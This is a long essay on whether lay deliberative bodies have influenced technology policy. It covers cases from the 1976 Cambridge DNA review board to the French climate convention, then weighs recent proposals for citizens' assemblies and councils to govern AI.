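None of them did research in biology, so they were not experts on recombinant DNA, but they were hardly a cross-section of the city. Two had served on the council they were advising, and at least three worked in health care. Krimsky was close to Science for the People, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025). A group chosen by lottery would probably have been less confident.

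The board had the narrow task of considering whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could request laboratory plans and reports from the universities and, with Sullivan's approval, hire consultants. Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four, and the council extended the moratorium until the board had finished.

The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the members heard about 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. They met twice a week. A volunteer group meeting for two hours a week would need a year to do as much. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The members ran the inquiry like a jury trial, hearing both sides, and asked whether the research was safe for the city "beyond all reasonable doubt".

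The public dispute among scientists seems to have helped the board's members a great deal. Park and Thacher attribute the board's critical approach partly to its access to opposing experts, who could point out weaknesses in Harvard's case. Krimsky recalled that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and theory, with little hard data.

#### Recommendations and the ordinance

In December 1976 the board decided unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* describes the January council meeting at which both George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that the board required EK2 bacteria in every P3 experiment. He thought this would be safe enough for P4 work, and he did not believe that any of the 12 other NIH-funded research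 sites had such a rule.

On 7 February 1977 the mayor proposed a total ban and lost. He then joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's proposals, while filing an affidavit to record his opposition, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) contained these main rules:

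| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Banned work | Anything the NIH classed as more hazardous than P3 with EK2 |
| Bacteria | At least EK2 for all P3 experiments; tests for purity and resistance to common antibiotics |
| Workers | Compulsory safety training; attempts to detect escaped organisms in their bodies; reports of unusual illnesses |
| University safety committees | At least one technician and one outside member whom the city approves |
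| City oversight | A Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposal and visit laboratories |
| Penalties | $200 a day, and possible closure |

The board had also asked the federal government to extend its rules to private companies and to keep a register of people who worked with recombinant DNA, neither of which a city could do itself.

#### Did the board make the difference?

The ordinance changed what scientists were allowed to do. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the provost that Cambridge had forbidden experiments he wanted to do, although the NIH permitted them. The city's health commissioner acknowledged he knew of no other place in the world with such prohibitions. Even after the ordinance passed, Walter Gilbert of Harvard did important cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory because he feared the local rules would delay him.

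These facts show that the ordinance mattered, but the board's influence depends on what the council would have done without the board. The council might have banned the research, since it had already halted the work by a single vote and the mayor wanted to end it for good. Or it might have let the moratorium expire, leaving only the NIH guidelines. Either result would have differed from the ordinance, so the board probably did change policy.

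The strongest reason to doubt the board's influence is that somebody else might have produced the same rules. Hayes said that the board had taken its additional safeguards from other groups' reports, and that the EK2 rule came from a study at the University of Michigan. Both universities already had to follow the NIH guidelines to keep their grants, so the board can take credit only for what its rules added to them, which The Harvard Crimson calls slight. The objection has some force, but it mainly concerns originality, and a lay group can be the reason a city adopts a safeguard without having invented it.

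#### What happened afterwards

Later in 1977, three former board members advised the new Biohazards Committee on how to monitor the research (Dahl 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). Even so, the system nearly collapsed. In 1978 the council passed an ordinance that accidentally repealed the DNA rules, and nobody seems to have noticed at first. By spring 1979 the committee had lost too many members to function.

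Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, revived it. The company wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT, and discovered the mistake when it wrote to the city in 1980. Its managers preferred Cambridge to a town with no rules because they thought Cambridge had already had its dispute, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. The review board reconvened to question Biogen about its waste, and learned that some nearby homes had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste on site. The council passed a revised ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one.

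Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict rules helped anchor the biotechnology industry in Cambridge. Scheffler's evidence from Biogen's internal documents supports this, though the company also wanted to be near the universities. Other towns copied the approach, and by 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had their own rules. Biogen was preparing to spend millions of dollars on a site, so it cared more about having clear rules than lenient ones. An AI company that trains its models in one place and sells them everywhere has less reason to value a particular city's rules.

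The research has caused no known public health crisis, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The board may have overestimated the danger, or its safeguards may have helped, but places with weaker rules also have a good record, which suggests the danger was small. Nobody could have known that in 1976, so it seems fairer to judge the board on the evidence it had.

The board's task was also narrow. Park and Thacher complained that the board never examined who would benefit from genetic engineering or how people would use it, and the board's own report described the wider ethical issues as outside its charge. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the debate concentrated on accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. A panel on AI could easily repeat this mistake if its sponsor asked only whether a company's product was reliable.

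### Consensus conferences

Denmark made lay judgement part of its technology policy during the 1980s. Its parliament created the Danish Board of Technology, which developed the consensus conference. In a consensus conference, about fifteen lay people spend two weekends preparing and choosing questions, then put them to experts in public for several days and write a report. The Board sent the reports to members of parliament, who did not have to follow them.

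The usual example of success is the first Danish consensus conference, held in 1987 on gene technology in industry and agriculture. The panel opposed public funding for genetic engineering of animals, and parliament left such projects out of its first biotechnology research programme. The timing was good because parliament was still deciding what to fund. But Denmark had passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology in 1986, so politicians were already cautious and might have made the same choice without the panel.

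British organisers borrowed the format in 1994 for a conference on plant biotechnology. The Science Museum ran it, a public research council paid for it, and 16 lay people questioned the experts. According to Times Higher Education's *Lay panel to witnesses academic witnesses*, the organisers hoped the report would influence policymakers. A museum can attract an audience for a panel, but it doesn't make decisions about crops. A parliamentary body backed the Danish conferences, which gave their reports a regular route to politicians.

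Even that route was not permanent. Denmark ended the Danish Board of Technology's public funding in 2012, and it became an independent foundation.

### GM Nation and the National Citizens' Technology Forum

In 2003 the British government sponsored GM Nation, a national debate about whether farmers should grow genetically modified (GM) crops, and promised to respond in writing. An independent board oversaw more than 600 local meetings over six weeks, and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. More than half said they never wanted GM crops grown in Britain.

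Most of these people had selected themselves, so the organisers also brought together 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. They talked in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject and met again. They became more worried as they learned more, but remained less hostile than the people at the open meetings.

The government replied in March 2004. Against the wishes of most respondents, it rejected a general ban and approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions. The manufacturer then withdrew the maize, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic, and British farmers did not start growing GM crops commercially. Large field trials had found that the way farmers managed two other GM crops harmed wildlife, and supermarkets had been removing GM ingredients for years. The debate may have made ministers more careful, but these other causes are enough to explain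 why commercial growing did not begin.

The debate was also badly timed. The trial results came out in October 2003, a few weeks after the debate's organisers published their findings, so participants had to discuss the crops without the most important new evidence. A study group can avoid this by checking what research is due before it chooses a date.

The National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008 had an even weaker connection to government. US university researchers funded by the National Science Foundation brought together about 75 people at six sites to discuss technologies for enhancing human abilities. The groups met in person at the start and end and talked online in between. They generally prioritized treating illness over enhancing healthy people, and they wanted the government to monitor the technologies.

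The forum was mainly an experiment in whether people in different places could deliberate together, and it was informative about that. Nobody seems to have identified a policy that it changed, which is unsurprising because there was little policy on human enhancement to change, no decision was pending, and no agency had promised to respond.

### vTaiwan and ride-hailing

vTaiwan began after a government minister asked volunteer programmers at a hackathon in December 2014 to help build a way of discussing laws online. In 2015 it took up Uber. Taiwan's authorities considered the company's service illegal, taxi drivers were protesting, and many passengers liked it.

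Participants voted on one another's statements in Polis, the tool Anthropic later used for its experiment. At first they split into supporters and critics of Uber. As they added more statements, they found some that both groups accepted, such as requiring private drivers to have insurance and a professional licence. vTaiwan presented these to Uber, taxi associations and officials in a meeting that anyone could watch online. In 2016 the transport ministry created a new category of taxi that customers could book by app and that did not have to be painted yellow. Uber left Taiwan in early 2017 when fines increased, and returned a few months later working with licensed companies.

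Officials had no legal duty to use vTaiwan's results. They took part because they wanted to solve a problem, and livestreaming the meeting made it awkward for any side to deny afterwards what it had accepted. The main reason to doubt that vTaiwan caused the resulting policy is that Taiwan had to regulate Uber somehow, and many governments reached similar compromises on insurance and licensing without online deliberation. vTaiwan probably affected the details and made the compromise easier to accept, but it is less clear that Taiwan would have chosen a very different policy without it.

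This case is the most encouraging for a self-organised body because volunteers built the process and kept control of the method. But a minister had invited them before they began.

### The French climate convention

The recommendations of France's citizens' climate convention have been scrutinized more closely than any other panel's, though climate policy covers much more than technology. In 2019 the French government convened 150 randomly selected citizens to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". They worked for nine months, and dozens of experts helped them draft measures, according to the IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France*.

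President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filters" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. This was an unusually strong mandate. When the members proposed 149 measures in June 2020, Macron set three aside and committed to the other 146. A climate law followed in August 2021.

Two counts give quite different impressions of what happened to the proposals. In *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, written for the climate consultancy Carbone 4, Foulon and Delage compared them with the bill as it stood in May 2021. In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) looked at the longer-term results.

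| Fate of the proposals | Foulon and Delage | Averchenkova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted as proposed | 18 (12%) | 20% |
| Adopted in part or modified | 105 (70%) | 51% |
| Not adopted | 26 (17%) | 29% |

Foulon and Delage called the result a set of broken promises, while Averchenkova and colleagues concluded that the convention had more impact than people generally assume. Yet Foulon and Delage report the higher total for the first two rows, 83% against 71%. The dispute is mostly about the middle row, because "modified" can cover changes of very different sizes. For instance, the members wanted half of the products in shops to be available without packaging by 2030, but the bill required larger shops to devote a fifth of their floor space to such sales.

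The members, who knew what they had meant by each proposal, gave the government an average score of 3.3 out of 10 for carrying out the proposals. The bill's measures would not achieve the 40% cut, according to its own impact assessment.

The short-haul flights rule shows why a proposal's adoption doesn't prove its influence. The convention's members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours. The bill set the limit at two and a half hours, which Foulon and Delage say affected five routes that were unprofitable for Air France. But the government had already announced the same limit in spring 2020, before the convention reported, as a condition of rescuing Air France. The law extended the limit to other airlines, so the convention may have had some effect, but counting the measure as a modified success overstates that effect.

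The evidence is better elsewhere. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several of the recommendations were not part of the established political debate before the convention, which suggests that the members put new subjects on the agenda. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulations. This preference is the strongest reason to doubt that the convention changed policy, because a government that selects the measures it likes may be adopting ones it would have adopted anyway.

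The government was more responsive to detailed recommendations, so a lay group should probably write precisely. But the detail may not be why the government adopted them. Members may have found it easiest to write in detail about measures that officials and experts already understood.

### What comparisons of many panels show

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people write histories of panels that seem to have mattered. *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, by Pfeffer and Newig, examined more than 450 recommendations from climate assemblies in five countries. According to its full title, assemblies have rarely had this effect.

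*Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (Pfeffer, 2026) combines that work with several related studies. The assemblies consistently proposed more ambitious policies than their governments did. Their recommendations caused a change in only a minority of cases, by shifting the balance of power or speeding up action. They had influence mainly where political leaders handed over some authority and actively supported the process. Pfeffer concludes that political context and leadership may matter more than how well organisers design a panel.

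*Are citizen juries and assemblies on climate change driving democratic climate policymaking?* looks more closely at two British panels from 2019, in Leeds and Oxford. Interviews with councillors, officials and organisers suggested that the panels created momentum and supported policies the councils had already planned. This may still have been useful, since a councillor who wants a cycle lane can point to residents who agree with her. But the panel changes the decision only if the lane would otherwise have failed.

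### Why the tallies are too flattering

An adoption rate can greatly misrepresent a panel's influence. Suppose a panel makes 100 recommendations, 60 of which the government had already planned to carry out. The government carries out those 60 and four of the others. The panel's adoption rate is 64%, but it probably changed at most four decisions. Suppose another panel makes ten recommendations that the government had opposed, and the government adopts two. That panel's adoption rate is only 20%, but it changed a much larger share of the decisions it addressed.

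The people who tally implemented proposals often have something to gain from a high figure. An organiser needs to sell the next panel, a ministry wants to show that it listened, and a funder wants to see results. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate* calls itself independent, and it reports unfavourable findings. Still, the European Climate Foundation commissioned the original study, and a network devoted to climate assemblies published it. Graham Smith, one of its three co-authors, later said that nearly 70% of the proposals were "at least partially implemented" in *Citizens’ assemblies embody spaces of possibility and hope*, an interview with Missions Publiques, a company that runs such panels. His summary is fair, but it omits that only 20% of the proposals survived unchanged.

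Sponsors also choose the topics. In Ireland, assemblies preceded the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Pfeffer notes that politicians already recognised that the law had to change but feared the voters' reaction, so the assemblies allowed them to share the blame. Assemblies can influence policy this way if politicians would otherwise have waited another ten years. But the Irish cases are weak evidence of what happens when a panel asks a government to do something it does not want to do.

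For a fairer tally, an outsider would write down what the government already planned before the panel meets, and perhaps ask a few officials to predict what it would do over the next two years. Afterwards, the outsider would count only departures from those plans and predictions, and give more weight to the most important recommendations. A commons think tank could do this for its own reports at almost no cost, though it should expect a low score.

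### What governments did with public comments on AI

Most governments that ask citizens about AI publish a document and invite written comments rather than convene a panel. Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied three such exercises in *Lost in Translation*. They examined how each government reached people, what background material it supplied, whether it tried to attract a broad range of people, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They also listed and classified the respondents, then placed each government on a standard scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide.

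| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models whose weights anyone can download | A roadmap for ethical AI |
| Time to reply | About nine weeks in 2023 | About five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Comments | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| From individuals | 36% of published comments | 74% | 1% |
| Evidence of use | A report linking some comments to measures | A general statement that officials had listened | A claim that comments had improved the text |

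Roughly one person in 50,000 replied in Australia, and one in a million in the United States. Low numbers are not disqualifying, since the French convention had only 150 members, but these respondents were self-selected. More than half of the Colombian replies came from academics. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, and its structure and content were the same as the draft's.

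Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. That seems right for the United States and Colombia but rather harsh for Australia, which also held roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. In its interim report, the Australian government replied to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual, and linked public concerns to measures such as a temporary group of experts to design safeguards. It is unclear whether the government would have set up the group anyway.

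In the American case, anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the agency's July 2024 report advised against restricting them for the time being. The report did not show how the comments had affected this conclusion. Companies and researchers had also argued for it, and officials may have preferred it from the start, so the agreement between the commenters and the agency does not establish that the comments influenced policy.

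These exercises show what a self-organised group can expect if it submits a report through the usual channel. They involved written comment and hardly any deliberation, so they cannot show how governments respond to a lay group's considered judgement. The Campaign for AI Safety planned to answer an Australian consultation in 2023, where a group in its position would at least have had a chance of a reply.

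### The conditions that recur

| Case | Decision still open | Sponsor with authority | Good timing | Duty to reply | Organised follow-up | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge board | Yes | Yes | Yes | In effect | Yes | Probable |
| Danish conference, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some | Plausible |
| GM Nation | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Little | Weak |
| US forum, 2008 | No | No | No | No | Little | None known |
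| vTaiwan on Uber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Informal | Yes | Plausible, on details |
| French convention | Partly | Yes | Yes | A public promise | Yes | Plausible for some measures |

Public deliberation most plausibly influenced policy where decision-makers had not yet made up their minds and needed an answer by a certain date. In Cambridge, the moratorium was about to expire, so the council had to act when the board reported. A formal duty to reply seems to matter less, since the British government kept its promise to answer GM Nation and still rejected the majority's view. The table covers only six cases, and some of its entries are debatable, so it can suggest but not prove which conditions help.

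A self-organised group is freer than a convened panel to choose which open decision to study, because no sponsor limits it to convenient subjects. It can ask an official which decisions about AI are due in the next year, who will make them and when, and then plan its work backwards from the date of the one it chooses. For example, a school board that has to renew its tutoring software in June needs a report by about April.

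The group cannot give itself authority, but it can look for an undecided decision-maker who has it. Cambridge had no control over science policy, so it used its power over public health. The highest court in Massachusetts later confirmed, in a case about toxic chemicals, that towns could set stricter health rules than the federal government. Local bodies today decide what software schools and hospitals buy and, in many places, where companies may build data centres. These decisions affect fraud, privacy, jobs and electricity bills much more than they affect the risk of extinction or loss of control over AI. National governments and AI companies make most of the decisions about those larger risks, so a lay group would usually have to go through a legislator or a parliamentary inquiry.

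In *Political embedding of climate assemblies*, Pfeffer and Newig advise organisers to consider first how politicians will use a panel, and to welcome some of this strategic use. That is sensible if the aim is influence, but a group that thinks too much about what a councillor can use may stop telling her what she does not want to hear. To avoid this, it could agree on the question and the date with her, but choose its evidence and reach its conclusions independently.

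A group can sometimes use existing procedures that oblige the government to respond. In Britain, the government responds to petitions on Parliament's website that gain 10,000 signatures. In the United States, courts can overturn a federal regulation if the agency ignored an important comment on the draft. This does not apply when an agency is only gathering views for a report, as one did on AI models in 2024. A group without either option can ask an official to promise in writing, before the study starts, to accept or reject each recommendation and explain why. Proposals to make citizens' assemblies binding would go much further, but they need legislation.

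A standing body should do best at follow-up, because most panels disband just as officials begin to act. Cambridge's rules lapsed by accident while the committee responsible for them was losing members. Biogen found the mistake, but a volunteer who checked the city's ordinances once a year would have caught it earlier.

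## Proposals for a formal citizens' role in AI decisions

A lay group that wants to influence a decision about AI has to find one that hasn't been made yet and persuade the decision-makers to listen. In 2025 and 2026, several writers and campaigns proposed giving citizens a regular role in such decisions instead. The proposals differ most in what would make a company or government comply.

| Proposal | Who convenes | Who sits | What they decide | Why anyone would comply |
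|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-tier consultation | AI companies, then governments and the UN | Chatbot users, then online groups, then citizens' assemblies | What AI should do and never do | Reputation, and penalties for countries that refuse |
| Assembly as witness | Someone independent of AI companies and governments | A cross-section of humanity | The pace of the most advanced AI | Each rival would trust the others to slow down too |
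| People's AI Constitution Council | The US government | 100 Americans chosen at random | Which constitutions AI models may follow | Access to federal contracts |
| Binding British assemblies | The British government | Juries of ordinary people | What role AI should play in people's lives | A government commitment or a law |
| Citizens' Track | Anyone, with a shared toolkit | People whom local organisers invite | Messages for UN talks | At most, a promise to listen |

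By early December 2026 none of these bodies had power over any AI decision. They are still designs and campaigns, with very few results.

### A worldwide consultation in three tiers

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) argued for involving citizens chosen by lottery. Landemore would prefer to spend several years holding meetings in as many countries as possible, but her August 2026 plan begins with the fastest method because she assumes there may not be time.

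In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft within months and show where regions disagreed. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft together online, with help from AI facilitators, and correct it. In the third tier, countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would accept, amend or replace the text. If a crisis came before this process finished, the latest draft would still be available.

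This order is a reasonable answer to the objection that deliberation is too slow for AI. Some deliberation is also faster than critics assume. According to Audrey Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, 447 people in Taiwan discussed deepfake adverts online, software summarised their discussions the same day, and a law followed. The subject was easy because hardly anyone defends fraudulent adverts. In an emergency even a day may be too long, so *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends that an assembly set limits for officials beforehand.

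The first tier is technically feasible. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. But a chatbot with a billion monthly users reaches only about one person in eight, and collecting more answers does not correct for self-selection.

Company control matters most when someone must condense millions of answers into one page. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation into the apparent values of 25 leading models, which were often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries used for comparison. Some models were more secular or individualist than any society. She suggests having several models debate the draft, because their disagreements might leave a record, but concedes that a few companies would control all the models.

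A commons think tank could run a simpler check if the companies published a random sample of 1,000 answers with the names removed. Its members could write their own summary of the sample and compare it with the models' draft. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the draft.

Landemore expects the final text to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners cite. She also expects countries that refused to take part to lose access to joint safety research and chip supplies. That would be a much stronger incentive, but it would need the cooperation of the countries that control the chips, most importantly the United States, whose companies the text would most need to restrain.

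Without such a commitment, the consultation may attract many people and change nothing. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes analyses of this risk in online participation under the Obama administration and in Singapore. Landemore addresses her plan to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta by name, so a lay group could keep a public page recording what each has agreed to do and when, with a blank for anyone who has not answered.

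### A witness to a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Within hours Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and made the same promise. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the race will continue anyway, because each company fears its rivals will not slow down. The American and Chinese governments fear the same of each other, and American companies and officials use the fear of China as their main argument against binding rules.

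Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat for days. If one leaves to catch a hare, that hunter gets a small meal and the rest go hungry. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who expects somebody else to leave will go after a hare. In the AI version, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

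The table shows the game for two rivals, with invented payoffs. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A does better by slowing down too (4 against 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 against 0). A's choice therefore depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B slowing down. On average, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so slowing down is better only if *p* is above two-thirds.

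More rivals make this harder, because a single defector is enough to make cooperation fail. If a company has four rivals and each will slow down with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that all four do so is about 66%. With the same payoffs, that is slightly too low for slowing down to be the company's better choice.

Assurance works by raising *p*, and it can also make the worst outcome less bad. If A could quickly detect cheating by B and resume its own work, slowing down alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, and A would need to be only 50% confident.

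None of this helps if a government values a lead more than a shared slowdown. If the 3s in the table were 5s, racing would be better whatever B does. That is the prisoner's dilemma, which Landemore and Tang reject as a description of AI because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. Their argument holds only if the leader believes this. If a lead is worth 5 when all goes well and nothing when AI causes a catastrophe, its average value falls below 4, the value of a shared slowdown, only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%. A government that put the chance at 1% would keep racing even if it were certain that its rival had stopped, so assurance can only work on governments that already take the danger seriously.

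#### Can an assembly supply the assurance?

Landemore and Tang think assurance needs verification and a witness whom every party believes. Evaluators can provide some of the verification, but AI companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use, so a rival has little reason to trust their verdict. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments.

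Members of a citizens' body could not inspect a laboratory themselves, so they would know only what the evaluators told them. Suppose two competitors, A and B, are developing AI, and A initially thinks there is a 50% chance that B will slow down. A then hears that the evaluators have found nothing wrong. How much this should reassure A depends on how likely it is that secret racing by B would have been discovered.

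| Chance that secret racing would become public | A's confidence that B has slowed down |
|---|---|
| 0% (no inspection) | 50% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 80% | 83% |

If evaluators detect 80% of secret racing but A expects them to withhold half of what they find, they fall in the middle row, and A's confidence stays below the two-thirds it needs to slow down. An assembly that guaranteed publication would move them to the bottom row, and A would slow down. Without inspection, an assembly leaves A's confidence at 50%, however much people respect its members.

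An assembly could supply part of the assurance by giving people confidence that the inspectors are honest. It would need the power to choose the evaluators, question them without the company present and publish their conclusions. A joint inspectorate staffed by rival companies could do this too, and would understand the evidence better. But citizens have no career in AI to protect, and they could reasonably decide how much risk is acceptable, which the companies now decide for themselves.

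Secrecy limits the role further. Evaluators may learn trade secrets or find security weaknesses, and several hundred strangers are unlikely to keep these secret. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Kris Rose, who works on AI at IBM, wants much more public involvement but would leave matters such as national security to experts. The assembly could instead agree on a few questions in advance, such as whether a company has begun a training run above a certain size, and receive only yes or no answers, but members could then say very little about how reliable those answers were.

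Chinese participation may be the hardest problem. A worldwide lottery in proportion to population would give China about 17% of the seats and the United States about 4%. Organisers could hardly recruit inside China without the state's permission, and American officials would doubt that members recruited with that permission could speak freely. Chinese people living abroad would be easier to recruit, but the Chinese government would have no reason to accept their verdict.

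China wants a part in governing AI. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping opened a conference in Shanghai that included a meeting on AI governance with representatives from dozens of countries. But that meeting was between governments, so it is weak evidence that China would let a group of citizens judge its companies. I expect the American and Chinese governments would trust inspectors they had each helped choose more than they would trust such a group.

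No global assembly on AI seems to have met yet. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, but its first subject was climate. Connected by Data reported in its *Annual Report 2025–26* that it had helped with a fundraising plan for a global assembly on AI.

Before any assembly exists, a commons think tank could track the promises of access that Amodei and Altman made. Its members could ask each company who its evaluators are, what they may see, who pays them and whether they can publish without permission. They could repeat the questions every three months and publish the answers side by side. This requires no technical knowledge and would help show whether verification was improving.

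### A council that chooses constitutions

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a narrower body with stronger enforcement. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models, like the one Anthropic wrote for Claude. A company that wanted to sell to the federal government would have to train its models to follow one of them.

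The members would choose among constitutions proposed by AI companies, universities, nonprofits, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, would analyse the proposed constitutions and test models trained on them. If advances in AI made a constitution inadequate, CAISI could reconvene the council and suggest amendments.

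Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, though Frazier thinks few would. He also expects large firms and other customers to prefer models that meet the federal standard, so the council's choices would spread beyond those contracts. Of the five schemes, this one gives companies the most convincing reason to comply, because they would lose money by ignoring the council.

Letting a company choose among three constitutions weakens the proposal, because the company has to satisfy only one. If two required a model to refuse to help with mass surveillance and the third did not, a company that wanted to sell surveillance tools would pick the third. The council could prevent this by first agreeing on a few rules that every constitution had to contain. The government would also need to test whether a model followed its constitution, which Anthropic's 2023 experiment did not do.

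A council of 100 can also differ from the public by chance. If 55% of Americans preferred one constitution to another, a random council would give it fewer than 50 votes about 13% of the time. That is tolerable for a decision that the next council can reverse two years later. Finding people who can serve that long may be a harder problem, since those with small children or insecure jobs would be the most likely to decline.

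Frazier's proposal does too little to protect the briefing from industry influence. Experts from government and industry would compile it, with CAISI probably checking the material, so companies would help brief the council members who were judging their constitutions. A commons think tank could prepare an independent guide. It might take 30 difficult requests, such as a teenager asking a chatbot to keep a secret from her parents, and explain what each candidate constitution would have the model do. Council members could compare these responses much more easily than three long documents.

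Rose supports the idea of a council as a step from public input to public oversight, but no such council exists. He also lists American public consultations on AI, including a civic assembly in Snohomish and the Common Ground Panels in Utah. A lay group could offer its guide to bodies like these without waiting for federal action. The council would govern how models behave, so it would have no say over how fast companies build more powerful ones.

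### Binding assemblies in Britain

Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded Pull the Plug, which campaigns for legally binding assemblies. According to its *About Us* page, the campaign wants the British government to pay for the assemblies and carry out their decisions. If the government refuses, the campaign says it will set one up itself.

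A citizens' assembly's decisions can be binding to different degrees. A minister's promise to act on them holds only as long as the minister wants to keep it, as the members of the French climate convention discovered. Parliament could pass a law requiring ministers to act on the decisions, but a later Parliament could repeal it. An assembly set up by a campaign has no power to bind anyone.

A law of that kind would also give a few hundred people authority over nearly 70 million others. Supporters can reply that everyone would have had a chance of selection, and that members would have heard evidence most voters never see. But voters could not remove the members, and a second assembly might decide differently. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises researchers' attention to small, temporary bodies of this kind and recommends studying the lasting publics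 through which people shape collective behaviour. A union member who dislikes the union's AI policy can argue against it again next year, but an assembly has usually disbanded by then.

A weaker law would avoid most of this difficulty. It could require Parliament to vote on each recommendation within six months and ministers to publish their reasons for rejecting any recommendation. The final decision would stay with people voters can remove, and the government could not quietly drop a proposal it disliked.

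Support for a binding assembly has been small but is probably growing. An earlier petition on UK Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens' Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, cited the danger of extinction and the possible loss of millions of jobs. It needed 10,000 signatures for a government response and had 85 when it closed on 24 September 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's page on the petition. The same page lists a petition for watermarks on AI-generated material with 3,084 signatures. These totals suggest that the idea of an assembly does not spread by itself, and that people respond more readily to a specific rule than to a new procedure. They do not show that people opposed an assembly, since most had presumably never heard of the petition.

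Pull the Plug was founded after that petition closed. By autumn 2026 it had about 300 members and an anonymous donor from the technology industry, according to srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, which cites the Guardian. News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the group's London march on 5 December 2026 drew hundreds of people and had the support of Amnesty International, Good Law Project and Black Lives Matter UK. By then the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for urgent regulation of AI after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026). Ministers can meet the demand for regulation without agreeing to binding assemblies. Transformer notes that earlier movements on climate and economics also called for assemblies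 and rarely made much progress.

Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI* advertised a discussion for the evening of the march about the "democratic people's mandate" from what it called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. An assembly's results are a mandate in the sense of a commitment only if a decision-maker agreed beforehand to act on them. When a campaign promotes an assembly's findings, sceptics will want to know who paid for the assembly, how the organisers chose the members and witnesses, and how many people disagreed. A commons think tank with no stake in the campaign could collect and publish those facts. It could also draft the assembly's question and have someone from an AI company and someone from Pull The Plug check it for slant.

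### The Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track on AI would start with local groups and connect them to international talks. It grew out of a March 2026 online meeting of more than 50 people, who drew on a similar climate track launched at the 2025 UN climate conference, according to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026). Connected by Data, the nonprofit behind the People's Panel on AI, is the track's temporary secretariat.

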